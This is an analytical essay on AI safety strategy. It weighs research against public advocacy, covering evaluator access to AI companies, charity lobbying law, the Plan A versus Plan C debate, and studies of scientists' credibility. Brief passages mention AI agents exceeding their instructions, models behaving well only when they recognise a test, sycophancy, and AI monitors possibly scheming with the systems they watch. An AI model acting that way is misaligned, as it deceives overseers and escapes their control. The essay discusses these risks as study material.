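OpenAI's chief executive had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise but is glad it exists, since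 nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything.

An assessor in this position needs the trust of two groups. One is the company, which has to believe that its secrets are safe. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are working on, and they refer to it by a codename.

The public has to trust those who assess AI developers because it can't see all the evidence they saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check a good part of the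 reasoning behind them.

An assessor that campaigns might lose the trust of both companies and the public. A company could hesitate to share secrets with an organisation that was urging the public to shut it down, and people who like AI might suspect that the organisation had decided on its findings beforehand. Researchers have run experiments on the risk to public trust in other sciences. The risk to company trust is plausible, but there is no clear case of an assessor losing access because it campaigned. Speaking in public evidently does not disqualify an assessor, since Apollo's chief executive has testified about misaligned AI in the US Senate and Apollo is one of OpenAI's four assessors.

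### The price of access

An organisation that never campaigns may still keep quiet to stay on good terms with the companies. The best evidence is METR's account of its exercise in early 2026. Its staff wrote that METR depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected the design of the exercise and their judgements during it. Any of the four companies could have withdrawn without the public hearing of it, and a reader commented that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant".

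*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. It also worked from a research centre that hosted some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for financial auditors. Shlegeris also sees substantial risks to the judgement of people who work inside AI companies. Embedded assessors now work there too, although other organisations pay them.

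Access has not entirely stopped METR from criticising its hosts. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This was a public disagreement with Anthropic on an important point, and a campaign group without access could not have made it with any authority. The terms have also improved since the spring, when a company could leave the exercise without the public being told. Still, the criticism was mild, and outsiders cannot know whether the full evidence would have supported something harsher.

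Another difficulty for the research-only case is that assessors may depend on public pressure they avoid creating themselves. According to Сизов, Anthropic gave assessors access after several weeks in which news of AI agents exceeding their instructions had strengthened calls for independent checks. If Holly Elmore was right that public pressure makes companies want evaluations, assessors owe some of their access to that pressure.

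### Demonstrations instead of theory

Researchers can also argue that their results persuade people better than any campaign. This idea was already common in 2023, when interviews began for *Big Picture AI Safety*, a study of 17 AI safety experts' views on the field's strategy that the research organisation FAR AI published in 2024. Nine of the experts worried that the field relied too much on abstract arguments. One of the nine, Alex Turner, criticised loose analogies and people who did not look for ways to test their theories. Evan Hubinger defended the older theoretical work, saying that there had been no capable general-purpose models to experiment on, but he thought the best work was now all empirical.

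David Krueger applied the point to politics. He said that people who do not know how AI works fill the gaps with "wildly optimistic assumptions". He wanted researchers to give policymakers specific technical facts, for example that nobody understands how neural networks work internally, and to show them effective demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. Officials will find it harder to dispute a demonstration they have just watched than an analogy. Only people with technical skill can build such demonstrations honestly, which is a good reason for them to keep doing so.

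These were opinions, and the interviewer did not test whether demonstrations change anyone's mind. Nobody from MIRI was available, so the people most likely to defend theory were missing. The interviews also give outreach some support. Three of the 17 said that the field had underestimated what it could achieve by winning over the public and getting policy passed, and three thought the field was too close to the leading companies. But three thought it a mistake to advocate a pause, and only one favoured it. Krueger himself thought that people in the field were too scared of sensational phrases such as "AI might take over", which he considered clear and attention-grabbing.

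By late 2026, incidents involving the companies' own models had provided demonstrations that researchers did not have to stage. METR helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and its staff read thousands of logs. Most people will never read a report on those logs, but they may hear about such incidents from the video creators behind Team Human's petition. An organisation that does only research relies on others to tell the public what happened.

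## The case for dividing the work among separate organisations

A research organisation can leave public outreach to others only if others are doing it. Some people therefore think that AI safety needs both research and outreach, but that one organisation should seldom do both. They can agree with da Rui and Fournes that politicians need pressure, and with Leicht that research organisations are the wrong ones to apply it.

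### Different people for different work

This view draws on comparative advantage, the economic idea that people should do the work for which they give up least, even if they are better than others at everything. Suppose a researcher could win over ten legislators in the time she needs to finish one evaluation of an AI model. An organiser could win over eight in that time but could never finish the evaluation. Sending the researcher instead of the organiser would win over two more legislators but leave the evaluation undone.

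The example leaves out legislators who will listen only to a researcher, and meeting them may well be worth her time. Comparative advantage is also only a reason to give the two kinds of work to different people. One organisation could employ both, so the case for separate organisations needs another argument.

Hiring is one reason to divide the work. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) has a separate lobbying body, the CAIS Action Fund, whose *Action Fund Team* lists Varun Krovi, a former chief of staff on Capitol Hill, as executive director. Researchers may be poor judges of candidates for such a job, as CAIS's brief experience with a podcast host suggests.

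A good campaigner may be someone a research organisation could not employ. Amy Kremer, who chairs the campaign group Humans First, helped organise the rally that preceded the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, though she took no part in the attack. According to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, her record makes her loyalty to Trump hard to question, which helps her reach conservatives. That record would be a serious handicap in a laboratory whose findings both parties have to believe.

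Separation is meant to protect the research organisation's reputation from association with campaigning. Scientists in other fields have founded separate public-interest groups. Campaigners also benefit, because they don't have to clear slogans with researchers and can picket a company while assessors are working inside it.

### What American law allows

Tax law gives American organisations another reason to separate research from outreach, but only if the outreach includes substantial lobbying or any election campaigning. Chung (2024), in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, explains the two main legal forms. A 501(c)(3), or charity, may educate the public freely, but it may lobby only to a limited extent and may not take part in election campaigns. A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation, may lobby without limit and may also campaign in elections, as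 long as that is not its main activity. Donors can generally deduct gifts to a charity but not gifts to a 501(c)(4), so a research body has good reason to be a charity.

By default, lobbying must not be a "substantial part" of a charity's activities. Political Law Briefing's *Lobbying* (2026) notes that the tax authority, the IRS, has never said clearly how much is substantial. A charity can avoid this uncertainty by filing a one-page form, the 501(h) election, and accepting fixed limits. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* lists the current limits, which Congress set in 1976 and has not raised since.

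| Charity's yearly spending on its exempt purposes | Limit on all lobbying |
|---|---|
| up to $500,000 | 20% of spending |
| $500,000 to $1 million | $100,000 plus 15% of spending above $500,000 |
| $1 million to $1.5 million | $175,000 plus 10% of spending above $1 million |
| $1.5 million to $17 million | $225,000 plus 5% of spending above $1.5 million |
| above $17 million | $1 million |

A charity that spends $10 million a year may spend up to $650,000 of it on lobbying, which is $225,000 plus 5% of its spending above $1.5 million. It may spend no more than a quarter of that limit, $162,500, on grassroots lobbying, which means trying to influence legislation through public opinion. If it spent $400,000 on grassroots lobbying and nothing on lobbying legislators directly, it would be within the overall limit but $237,500 over the grassroots one, and it would owe a 25% tax on the excess,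 or $59,375. A charity that lobbies too much over a four-year period can lose its tax exemption, and the IRS warns that it cannot then become a 501(c)(4).

A lot of outreach does not count as lobbying. GovInfo's *Title 26—Internal Revenue Code § 4911* exempts non-partisan research, as well as technical advice that a legislative committee has requested in writing. Research may recommend a policy, provided it gives readers enough facts to judge for themselves and the charity does not send it only to people on one side. The limits apply only to attempts to influence legislation, so a book warning about superintelligence uses none of the allowance unless it calls for legislation, and a protest against a company's own conduct uses none either. Advertisements asking viewers to ring their senators about a bill could quickly use up $162,500.

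A research charity of this size can therefore inform the public and brief legislators without setting up another organisation. It needs a 501(c)(4) if it wants to run a mass campaign for a bill or take part in elections. Founding a second charity would not help, because the law counts two charities' lobbying together if one controls the other's decisions on legislation through the other's charter or votes on the other's board.

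### How organisations have divided the work

CAIS set up its Action Fund as a 501(c)(4) in 2023. The fund had two employees and income of $718,870 that year, according to Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund*. CAIS published a one-sentence statement on extinction in the same year, but the fund describes its purpose as maintaining American leadership in AI and protecting against national security threats, and it lists chip manufacturing first among its priorities. A lobbying body can adapt its language to Washington while the researchers go on writing for other researchers. But the fund has kept CAIS's name, so anyone it offends will still associate it with CAIS.

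Leicht opposes a broad movement but would accept groups that speak for one constituency on one issue. His example is Encode, which presents itself as a voice for young people and has made progress by working on legislation about child sexual abuse material. He imagines similar groups for workers or for artists worried about copyright. Leicht thinks such groups are harder to capture, and that their mistakes do less damage to safety organisations because people do not see them primarily as AI safety groups. But they are not always far removed from safety organisations. According to InfluenceWatch, a conservative watchdog's website, Encode and the CAIS Action Fund both backed SB 1047, the vetoed California bill. If people later discover that a youth group and a safety laboratory have the same donors, the distance Leicht values could look like concealment.

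A coalition reaches a wider range of people than a group with one constituency. More than 40 organisations display their logos on *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, but METR, Redwood Research, CAIS and MIRI do not. Attack of the Fanboy names supporters as politically far apart as Ralph Nader and Steve Bannon, and reports that Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, helped organise the meeting behind the declaration. A laboratory could not recruit such a range of people by publishing evaluations.

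The institute also connects several other public efforts. One of its co-founders helped start the Pro-Human AI Coalition, a body of more than 50 organisations that coordinates policy and develops campaign messages. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the institute has paid for 30 media projects about AI safety. This divides the work efficiently, but it also lets opponents trace the other efforts through the institute.

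Another proposal, from a communications specialist with a background in climate work, is for a body that would neither campaign nor study AI. Its model is Climate Outreach, a British charity that sorts the public into seven groups by their values, using a survey that began with 10,385 people. The charity finds out what moves each group and whom it trusts, then shares the results for free and trains people to use them. Because it is non-partisan, bodies that would not take advice from a campaign group, including local councils, can use its work. An AI version would ask the same seven groups about AI, test messages on them and train trusted people such as doctors and clergy.

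The proposal comes from someone who admits to being an outsider to AI safety and expects it to shift opinion modestly, by between a few percentage points and the low teens. An early reader asked whether public engagement was what AI safety lacked, and suggested starting with policy audiences.

Another good reason to keep message testing out of the laboratory is that the results could conflict with what its staff believe. In November 2025 the Seismic Foundation and two partners tested messages about AI risk and found that existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while jobs and children did best. A laboratory whose staff worry mainly about extinction could not follow this result without hiding what they think, but a neutral body could simply publish it.

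### Whether opponents notice the difference

Many opponents treat all these organisations as one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, alleged that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" was at work (Fortune, 2025). Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, puts research non-profits in one "sprawling network" with political action committees, philanthropies and advocacy groups. Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* calls CAIS and the Future of Life Institute front groups for Democratic donors. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) includes even METR, which makes no appeals to the public, and attacks METR's collaboration with the RAND Corporation and its chief executive's support for open borders.

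These texts are partisan, but much of the shared funding is real. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, distributes money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It supports Redwood Research with a $36 million grant, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). By early 2024 it had also given CAIS more than $10.5 million, according to Transformer, whose own main funder is Coefficient Giving. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, another leading donor to AI safety, were both early investors in Anthropic. These ties make it easy for Crozier (2026) to question the groups' independence in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*.

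Humans First shows how opponents can use such links against a campaign. CAIS's managing director and a colleague incorporated the group in January 2026, and CAIS lent it money. It launched in March with a left wing and a right wing. Opponents of regulation traced its ties to CAIS and, through CAIS, to Moskovitz, and called the group astroturf. In April it became a purely conservative organisation under Kremer. In the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), she said that Moskovitz had given CAIS nothing for several years and that Humans First had already separated from CAIS when she joined. But by summer the group still had not repaid the loan, and she would not say how much it was.

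Transformer found that this criticism came mostly from X and private conversations in Washington, but seemed to have played a significant part in the change. Kremer and others involved explain the split differently, saying that conservatives and progressives need different language and do not trust joint organisations. One critic also claimed, apparently wrongly, that AI had generated pictures of the group's protesters. More than 30 people attended a protest against a data centre in New Jersey, and most of those the reporter spoke to knew little about Humans First except its name.

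Campaigners, as well as researchers, have reason to want a real separation. People usually argue for it because they fear that campaigners will damage researchers, but in Kremer's case the association mainly damaged the campaigners. Some conservatives minded the link to CAIS's donors more than Kremer's part in the January 2021 rally.

Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, replies that industry insiders and political groups are promoting these attacks for their own reasons, though he accepts that many safety groups are well funded. If he is right, no arrangement will satisfy the attackers. Separation could still matter to undecided people, and AI companies evidently can tell the organisations apart, since Anthropic announced METR's new access less than a month after the Foundation for Freedom Online's attack. Government officials are harder to persuade. Johnston writes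 that the attacks have swayed several politicians and even the White House, and Leicht reported in 2025 that senior officials readily dismissed advice they could link to the big safety funders.

### What real separation would require

Legal independence is too low a standard. The tax code treats two charities as linked only if one can control the other's position on legislation, so they could share a founder, a main donor and many friends and still count as independent. A research body that wanted real distance could not found campaign groups or lend them money. It also could not share its name with them, as CAIS does with its Action Fund.

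Separate funding is harder to arrange because the field has few large donors. Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, which existed to persuade Congress to pass strong AI safety laws. He could not get money from the traditional donors and warned that the group would have to close within 30 days unless it found some elsewhere. Other funding exists, but it can create a conflict of interest when it comes from an AI company. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) describes a 501(c)(4) with ties to three political action committees. Anthropic gave the group $20 million of its money.

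Where organisations share donors, the next best thing is to disclose the overlap. Campaign groups set up as 501(c)(4)s are not legally required to reveal who funds them, according to Alliance for Justice's *Primer on Social Welfare Organizations* (2018). Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* reports that the Secure AI Project, which promotes state laws and whose leader spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, does not publish its donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* argues that secrecy is worst when a 501(c)(4) passes money to super PACs, which otherwise have to name their donors.

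Sapiens First, a group that organises voters, says that researchers from AI safety non-profits advise it informally and that it keeps their names private. That may protect the researchers for a while, but when somebody discovers the link, it will look worse for having been hidden. No rule can stop researchers and campaigners from being friends, but they can disclose those friendships, as METR did with its staff's ties to people at AI companies.

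Public disagreement would be better evidence of independence than any of these rules, and it would not require new donors. For example, METR's low estimate of the risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was inconvenient for campaigners who want an immediate pause. An organisation that worked for those campaigners would have been tempted to leave the estimate out.

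## How the difficulty of alignment and the time left bear on the choice

Even if some organisations specialise in research and others in outreach, the field must still decide how much money and talent each kind should get. People disagree about this largely because nobody knows whether researchers can solve alignment in the time they have, or whether governments would ever agree to a pause. Someone who is hopeful about research and doubtful about a pause will want to fund laboratories, while someone with the opposite beliefs will want to fund campaigns, even if they agree on everything about movements and reputations.

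### Plan A and Plan C

*Against SURA*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2026), started the fullest recent argument about these beliefs. He simplifies a list of plans by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, into two.

Plan A is a global pause, which Alexander hopes would last for decades. Researchers would use the time to work on alignment or on raising human intelligence, or governments would strengthen the pause until it could last indefinitely.

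Plan C is for a world where governments don't agree in time and the race goes on. Suppose two companies that take alignment seriously are two months ahead of the best company that doesn't. They would stop together for those two months, put everything into alignment, and then, just before the rival catches up, release a superintelligence they hope is aligned. They would stop late in the race so that they could do the research with AI systems close to superintelligence. Alexander calls this dangerous but finds it hard to think of anything better if a global pause fails.

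Preparing for Plan A means informing the public, educating politicians and developing technology to check that countries keep to a treaty. Preparing for Plan C means persuading companies to care about alignment, keeping those companies ahead, making sure they will use up their lead when the time comes, and staffing them with good alignment teams. Alexander writes that until about 2023, most people in AI safety thought Plan A had little chance and prepared for Plan C. ChatGPT drew the public's attention to AI, and he thinks it was right to put more effort into Plan A after that. But he now meets newcomers who have never heard of Plan C, or who think it is a trick to distract them from Plan A.

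Alexander objects to an attitude he calls SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". As he describes them, its supporters hold that a company worried about alignment must stop even if its rivals carry on. They also think the company's employees should resign, including those who work on alignment, and that a worried country should restrict AI whatever China does. Alexander argues that this throws away the chance of carrying out Plan C for little or no increase in the chance of Plan A.

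### The replies

In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), Mowshowitz argues that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. He grants what he considers Alexander's strongest point, that a global pause probably won't happen and that many of humanity's chances of survival lie in Plan C. But he expects, without being certain, that reasonable forms of SURA would help even Plan C on balance. He also agrees that the world as a whole should prepare for both plans but doubts that each person or group has to, which a non-profit could take as permission to specialise.

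Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, thinks Alexander attacked the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a leading company announces that it has halted its largest training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments too. It defines the halt to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with everybody else. It moves staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if its rivals don't follow. The company would lose some of its lead but keep its staff, so much of Alexander's charge would not apply.

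Irving also argues that companies would not necessarily find it easier to promise a pause on condition that others join, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals, which companies seldom do. Irving's own plan seems to have the same problem, since the company would have to judge whether its rivals were following before deciding to resume.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Plan C itself in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He sees little practical difference between Plan C and openly racing to dominate the world through AI, because in both, people who believe they are the good side build the dangerous technology first. He wants people to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same, a principle he says he learned partly from Alexander's essays. He thinks AI circles around San Francisco have moved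 from building large coalitions to trusting small ones.

Alexander replied that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. He rejected only the idea that everyone should press the better side to surrender when bargaining fails, which he compared to asking good people to desert the Ukrainian army because war is evil. In *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), Ben Pace quotes this reply and offers a different comparison, in which drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government of Mexico and a group of citizens arms to overthrow it first, promising to then arrest the cartels and restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the citizens or arrest them as well.

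Which comparison fits better depends on how hard alignment is. Ukrainians would survive a Ukrainian victory, but if a careful company's superintelligence would kill everyone just as surely as a careless company's, there is no better side to support. If care makes a large difference, Alexander's comparison is closer. Just before the debate began, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic looks good to people who think the problems are hard but within reach of its methods, and that if the problems go well beyond those methods, the outlook is grim for everyone. Some of Anthropic's own staff are not reassuring about whether its methods will be enough. When Jacob Coxon resigned in September, Evan Hubinger, the company's alignment science lead, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic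 researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

### How much time there is

Plan C works only if the careful companies have a lead they can use up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a November essay that the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six months to a year (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). CA23 (2026) argues in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that Anthropic will probably end up with a lead of less than a month.

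In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) writes for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that a year or two would not be enough even with AI speeding up the safety research. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, the project wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by hard negotiation for an international deal. It would support resuming development only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and believes that companies can build AI safely. He and Lifland therefore disagree about both the difficulty of alignment and the time available, so they probably disagree about outreach too.

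According to the project's own modelling, milder measures gain little time. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve later ones. Lifland reports that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In the project's modelling, this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland is very uncertain about the waiting-period figures and thinks the estimate of two or three days is slightly too low.

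Nicholas Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, thinks there is no such hurry. He sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years, because AI systems lack the robots to keep themselves running afterwards and a sudden leap in ability is unlikely when each new model takes so much computing power. He concludes that a pause now would waste the careful companies' lead. (The AI company Mechanize sponsored the essay, though Decker says his views are independent.) Even if he is right about the three years, campaigners might still need to start now, because campaigns can be as slow as that of the British abolitionists, who took twenty years to get a ban on the slave trade.

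Building a political movement takes years, as research does, although people who expect superintelligence soon often conclude that research is too slow and only politics can help. If only a year or two remained, an organisation would do best to consider what its present staff could achieve in that time through research or outreach. Training new researchers or founding local groups would probably take too long.

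### What carries over to research non-profits

The SURA debate is mainly about AI companies, their employees and, to a lesser extent, countries. METR and Redwood Research don't train frontier models, so they have no training to stop. The strongest argument for staying in the race doesn't apply to them either. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post argued that a company shouldn't stop alone if it thinks things have about an 80% chance of going well when it moves quickly, and only 60% when somebody else does. A small non-profit could hardly lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points by buying advertisements.

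Alexander's charge does apply to some kinds of outreach. A campaign that persuades safety researchers to leave Anthropic weakens the teams that would have to carry out Plan C. It could also leave Buck Shlegeris with fewer people to persuade inside the companies. But an organisation that accepts everything in *Against SURA* could campaign for an international treaty without contradicting itself, since this would not involve asking anyone to resign. Alexander himself wants people to work as hard as they can for Plan A.

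The beliefs behind the debate also apply here, because a donor with a fixed sum has to divide it. In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, Seth Herd and cousin_it (2026) exchanged statements in private and revised them until both were willing to publish. By then, each had convinced the other on many points. Only two people took part, but their exchange suggests that the disagreement is at least partly about facts and reasoning, and that neither side has to give up its values to change its position.

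### An illustrative calculation

Simple arithmetic helps to show how much depends on these beliefs. The numbers here are illustrations, not estimates. Let *p* be the chance of a global pause, *a* the chance that humanity survives if there is one, and *c* the chance that it survives if there isn't. Then:

survival = *p·a* + (1 − *p*)·*c*

If *p* = 0.1, *a* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.4, the chance of survival is 0.08 + 0.36 = 0.44. If Alexander is right that some outreach harms Plan C, a campaign might lower *c* by 0.02, to 0.38. It would then have to raise *p* by about 4.3 percentage points, to 0.143, to bring the chance of survival back to 0.44. In general, outreach that lowers *c* by *d* has to raise *p* by *d*(1 − *p*)/(*a* − *c* + *d*) to break even.

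| Chance of survival without a pause (*c*) | Rise in *p* that makes up for a 2-point fall in *c* | Rise in *p* worth as much as a 1-point rise in *c* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.3 points | 1.2 points |
| 0.4 | 4.3 points | 2.3 points |
| 0.7 | 15 points | 9 points |

MIRI's leaders, who expect extinction by default, belong in the top row or above it. For them, a campaign that made a pause slightly more likely would be worthwhile even if it did some damage to Plan C. For someone in the bottom row, a campaign that did the same damage would have to more than double the chance of a pause to be worthwhile.

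The bottom row slightly understates the case for outreach, because it keeps *a* at 0.8. Someone who gives humanity a 70% chance in a race would probably give it more than 80% with decades to prepare. If *a* is 0.95, the 15 points fall to 6.7. A pessimist who puts *a* at 0.3 and *c* at 0.05 also needs 6.7 points. The case therefore depends on how much a pause would improve the odds, and believing that alignment is hard is not enough to justify outreach. People who agree about the danger can disagree about how much a pause would help.

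A pause may improve them less than its supporters hope. Decker argues that nobody will ever know for certain that alignment is solved, so a pause that lasted until someone did would never end. But a company about to release a superintelligence under Plan C would face the same uncertainty. Decker's answer is that people must settle for alignment being solved enough, and that standard could end a pause too. Researchers might also learn little about superintelligence from the weaker models available during a pause. Hubinger attributes the field's early reliance on theory to a lack of capable models to experiment on, though a pause in 2026 would leave researchers with far better models than they had then.

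The calculation so far assumes that outreach lowers *c*, but that assumption looks weak for most of what a research non-profit might do. A book or a video about AI risk doesn't take anyone off an alignment team, and Katja Grace thinks involving the public is not very dangerous. If outreach leaves *c* unchanged, any rise in *p* helps, provided a pause would improve the odds at all, and the drawback of outreach is that the same money could have funded research.

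The right-hand column of the table covers that case. At *c* = 0.05, a campaign that raises *p* by 1.2 points does as much good as research that raises *c* by one point. At *c* = 0.7, the campaign has to raise *p* by 9 points to match it. No single non-profit is likely to move either number by a whole point, but the ratios hold for smaller changes. The ratios also depend on how likely a pause already is. If *p* were 0.5, the figures in that column would fall by nearly half, because research meant for a world without a pause would be needed only half the time.

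Anyone using these figures still has to guess how much a million dollars would change *p* or *c*, and that guess could easily matter more than everything else in the calculation. Research can also affect *p* as well as *c*. Plan A needs verification technology that technical people have to invent, and MIRI's research on how governments could enforce a halt would help with a pause. Evidence from METR might persuade a government to want one. A technical organisation that believes in Plan A can therefore work towards it without addressing the public.

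### Whether AI will do the research

Plan C relies on AI systems to do much of the alignment research once they are good enough. In an older comment, Alexander preferred to ask how far 10,000 copies of GPT-6 would get with alignment in a subjective century, rather than whether the problem is easy or hard. That would be a million years of research labour, and if that labour were any good, the work of a few dozen people at a non-profit today would be very small by comparison.

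Lifland calls the companies' plans for this kind of help "nebulous". How much such help could achieve probably depends on the type of problem. If researchers can already measure a failure, such as a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, AI agents can try many remedies and keep whichever scores best. An organisation that pays people to invent methods by hand for such problems may waste its money.

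Other failures are much harder to score, such as when a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. Somebody has to decide which ideas for addressing these failures are worth pursuing before the results are in. Companies could ask AI systems to decide, but they would then have to trust those systems' judgement. Decker points out that people who use AI systems to monitor others cannot prove that the monitors are not scheming with the systems they watch, and the same doubt applies to AI systems that assess alignment research.

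A short lead would make this worse. Companies following Plan C could produce a vast number of research ideas in a month or two but have too few people who can tell which ones to trust.

Human research therefore looks most valuable where it consists of judgement: choosing problems, working out how to measure a failure that has no measure yet, and checking what the agents produce. An organisation whose staff do this work has a strong reason to keep them on it. If they mostly improve scores on known tests, the reason is weaker, and the organisation could consider moving some of its budget to outreach. Its researchers might not be good at outreach, but it could hire people who are.

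## Whether advocacy costs researchers their credibility

Moving part of its budget to outreach would hurt an organisation if people then stopped believing its research. Many scientists fear this, and social scientists have been testing whether it happens since 2014, mostly in experiments about fictional climate scientists. They show people either a scientist who only reports findings or one who also advocates, and ask how credible the scientist seems.

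A researcher can go further by supporting a policy, such as a pause, or by taking a political party's side, for instance by endorsing a candidate. She can also make an alarming prediction, such as that AI will probably kill everyone, without calling for any action. People who warn laboratories against "advocacy" often mean all three, but the evidence on each is very different.

### Supporting a policy

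John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University ran the best-known experiment in 2014 and published it in 2017. They had 1,235 American adults read a short biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and a Facebook post in which he promoted an interview he had given. The post came in six versions. In one, Wilson reported that atmospheric carbon dioxide had passed 400 parts per million. In others, he discussed the risks and benefits of several policies, called for action without saying what action, or backed a specific policy, either cutting emissions from coal-fired power stations or building more nuclear ones.

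One of Kotcher's co-authors wrote in The Conversation that Wilson's credibility fell only in the version about nuclear power, and Eos reported that the drop was slight. Trust in the scientific community as a whole did not noticeably decline. Kotcher concluded in The Scientist's *The Science of Science Advocacy* that climate scientists have "considerable latitude" to advocate.

The test was an easy one for Wilson, though. Participants saw only a post about an interview, and they rated every version as more scientific than political. He was an older white man, which fits the popular image of a scientist and may have given him more freedom. Conservatives found him less credible whatever he said. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) quotes Simon Donner of the University of British Columbia, who welcomed the study but warned that it should "not be mistaken as a green light".

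A single unpopular policy can't show why nuclear power was the exception. Much of the same team tested four topics in a larger experiment. In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) gave 2,453 American adults a newspaper opinion piece by Dr Wilson. Some read only about a danger, such as flu. Others also read a mild proposal, such as a law to put up signs about hand washing, or a strong one, such as a law requiring every American to get a yearly flu shot. A separate group had rated how controversial the proposals were.

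| Topic | Controversy of the strong proposal (1 to 5) | Effect of the strong proposal on credibility | Effect of the mild proposal on credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | 4.1 | −0.38* | +0.22 |
| Climate change | 3.8 | +0.01 | +0.29* |
| Marijuana | 3.5 | +0.17 | −0.05 |
| Severe weather | 3.2 | +0.26* | +0.28* |

The effects are in points on an eight-point scale, compared with describing the danger alone, and an asterisk marks those that are statistically significant. The loss over flu is about a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. (A programming error gave the scale eight buttons but labels from 1 to 7, which should have affected every version alike.)

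The more controversial the strong proposal was, the worse its effect on Wilson's credibility. Four topics are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the result on nuclear power. It suggests that scientists lose credibility when they advocate proposals many readers oppose, and can gain some when they advocate proposals readers like. Readers' views of Wilson's motives explained part of the effect, especially whether they thought he wanted to serve the public.

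A Dutch experiment also found a small gain in credibility. In *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) gave 996 people a text about replacing garden tiles with plants. Readers rated a professor who urged them to remove their tiles, and mentioned removing his own, as slightly more credible than one who kept to the facts. Average scores in all versions were between 5.1 and 5.3 out of 7. Although few people object to plants, readers who cared little about climate change tended to find the advocate less credible than the neutral professor. The advocate's readers also did not feel more called to act.

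### Joining a protest

Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, distinguish advocacy, which mostly goes through conventional channels, from activism, such as demonstrations and campaigns. In their first experiment, 491 Americans read about one environmental scientist who gave public lectures and shared findings with the media, and another who attended rallies and wrote to politicians. Readers thought the activist slightly less competent and more hypocritical (by about 0.15 standard deviations), though no less persuasive. In the second experiment, 636 people compared a scientist who had taken part in civil disobedience with one who only taught and did research. They also rated the activist as less competent and more hypocritical, and they trusted the activist's whole field less.

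The design of the first experiment may have increased the activist's loss of credibility. Each participant saw both scientists, which made the contrast hard to miss. The activist also told readers that the research was "closely aligned to my personal passions and my politics". A scientist who went to the same rallies without saying this might have lost less credibility.

*Out of the labs and into the streets* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, 2025) found that joining a protest did not reduce the credibility of the scientist who joined or of environmental scientists in general. Its 2,856 American participants read about a protest against oil and gas drilling, either a legal march or an act of civil disobedience. Depending on the version, a scientist joined the protest, a scientist endorsed it, or no scientist appeared.

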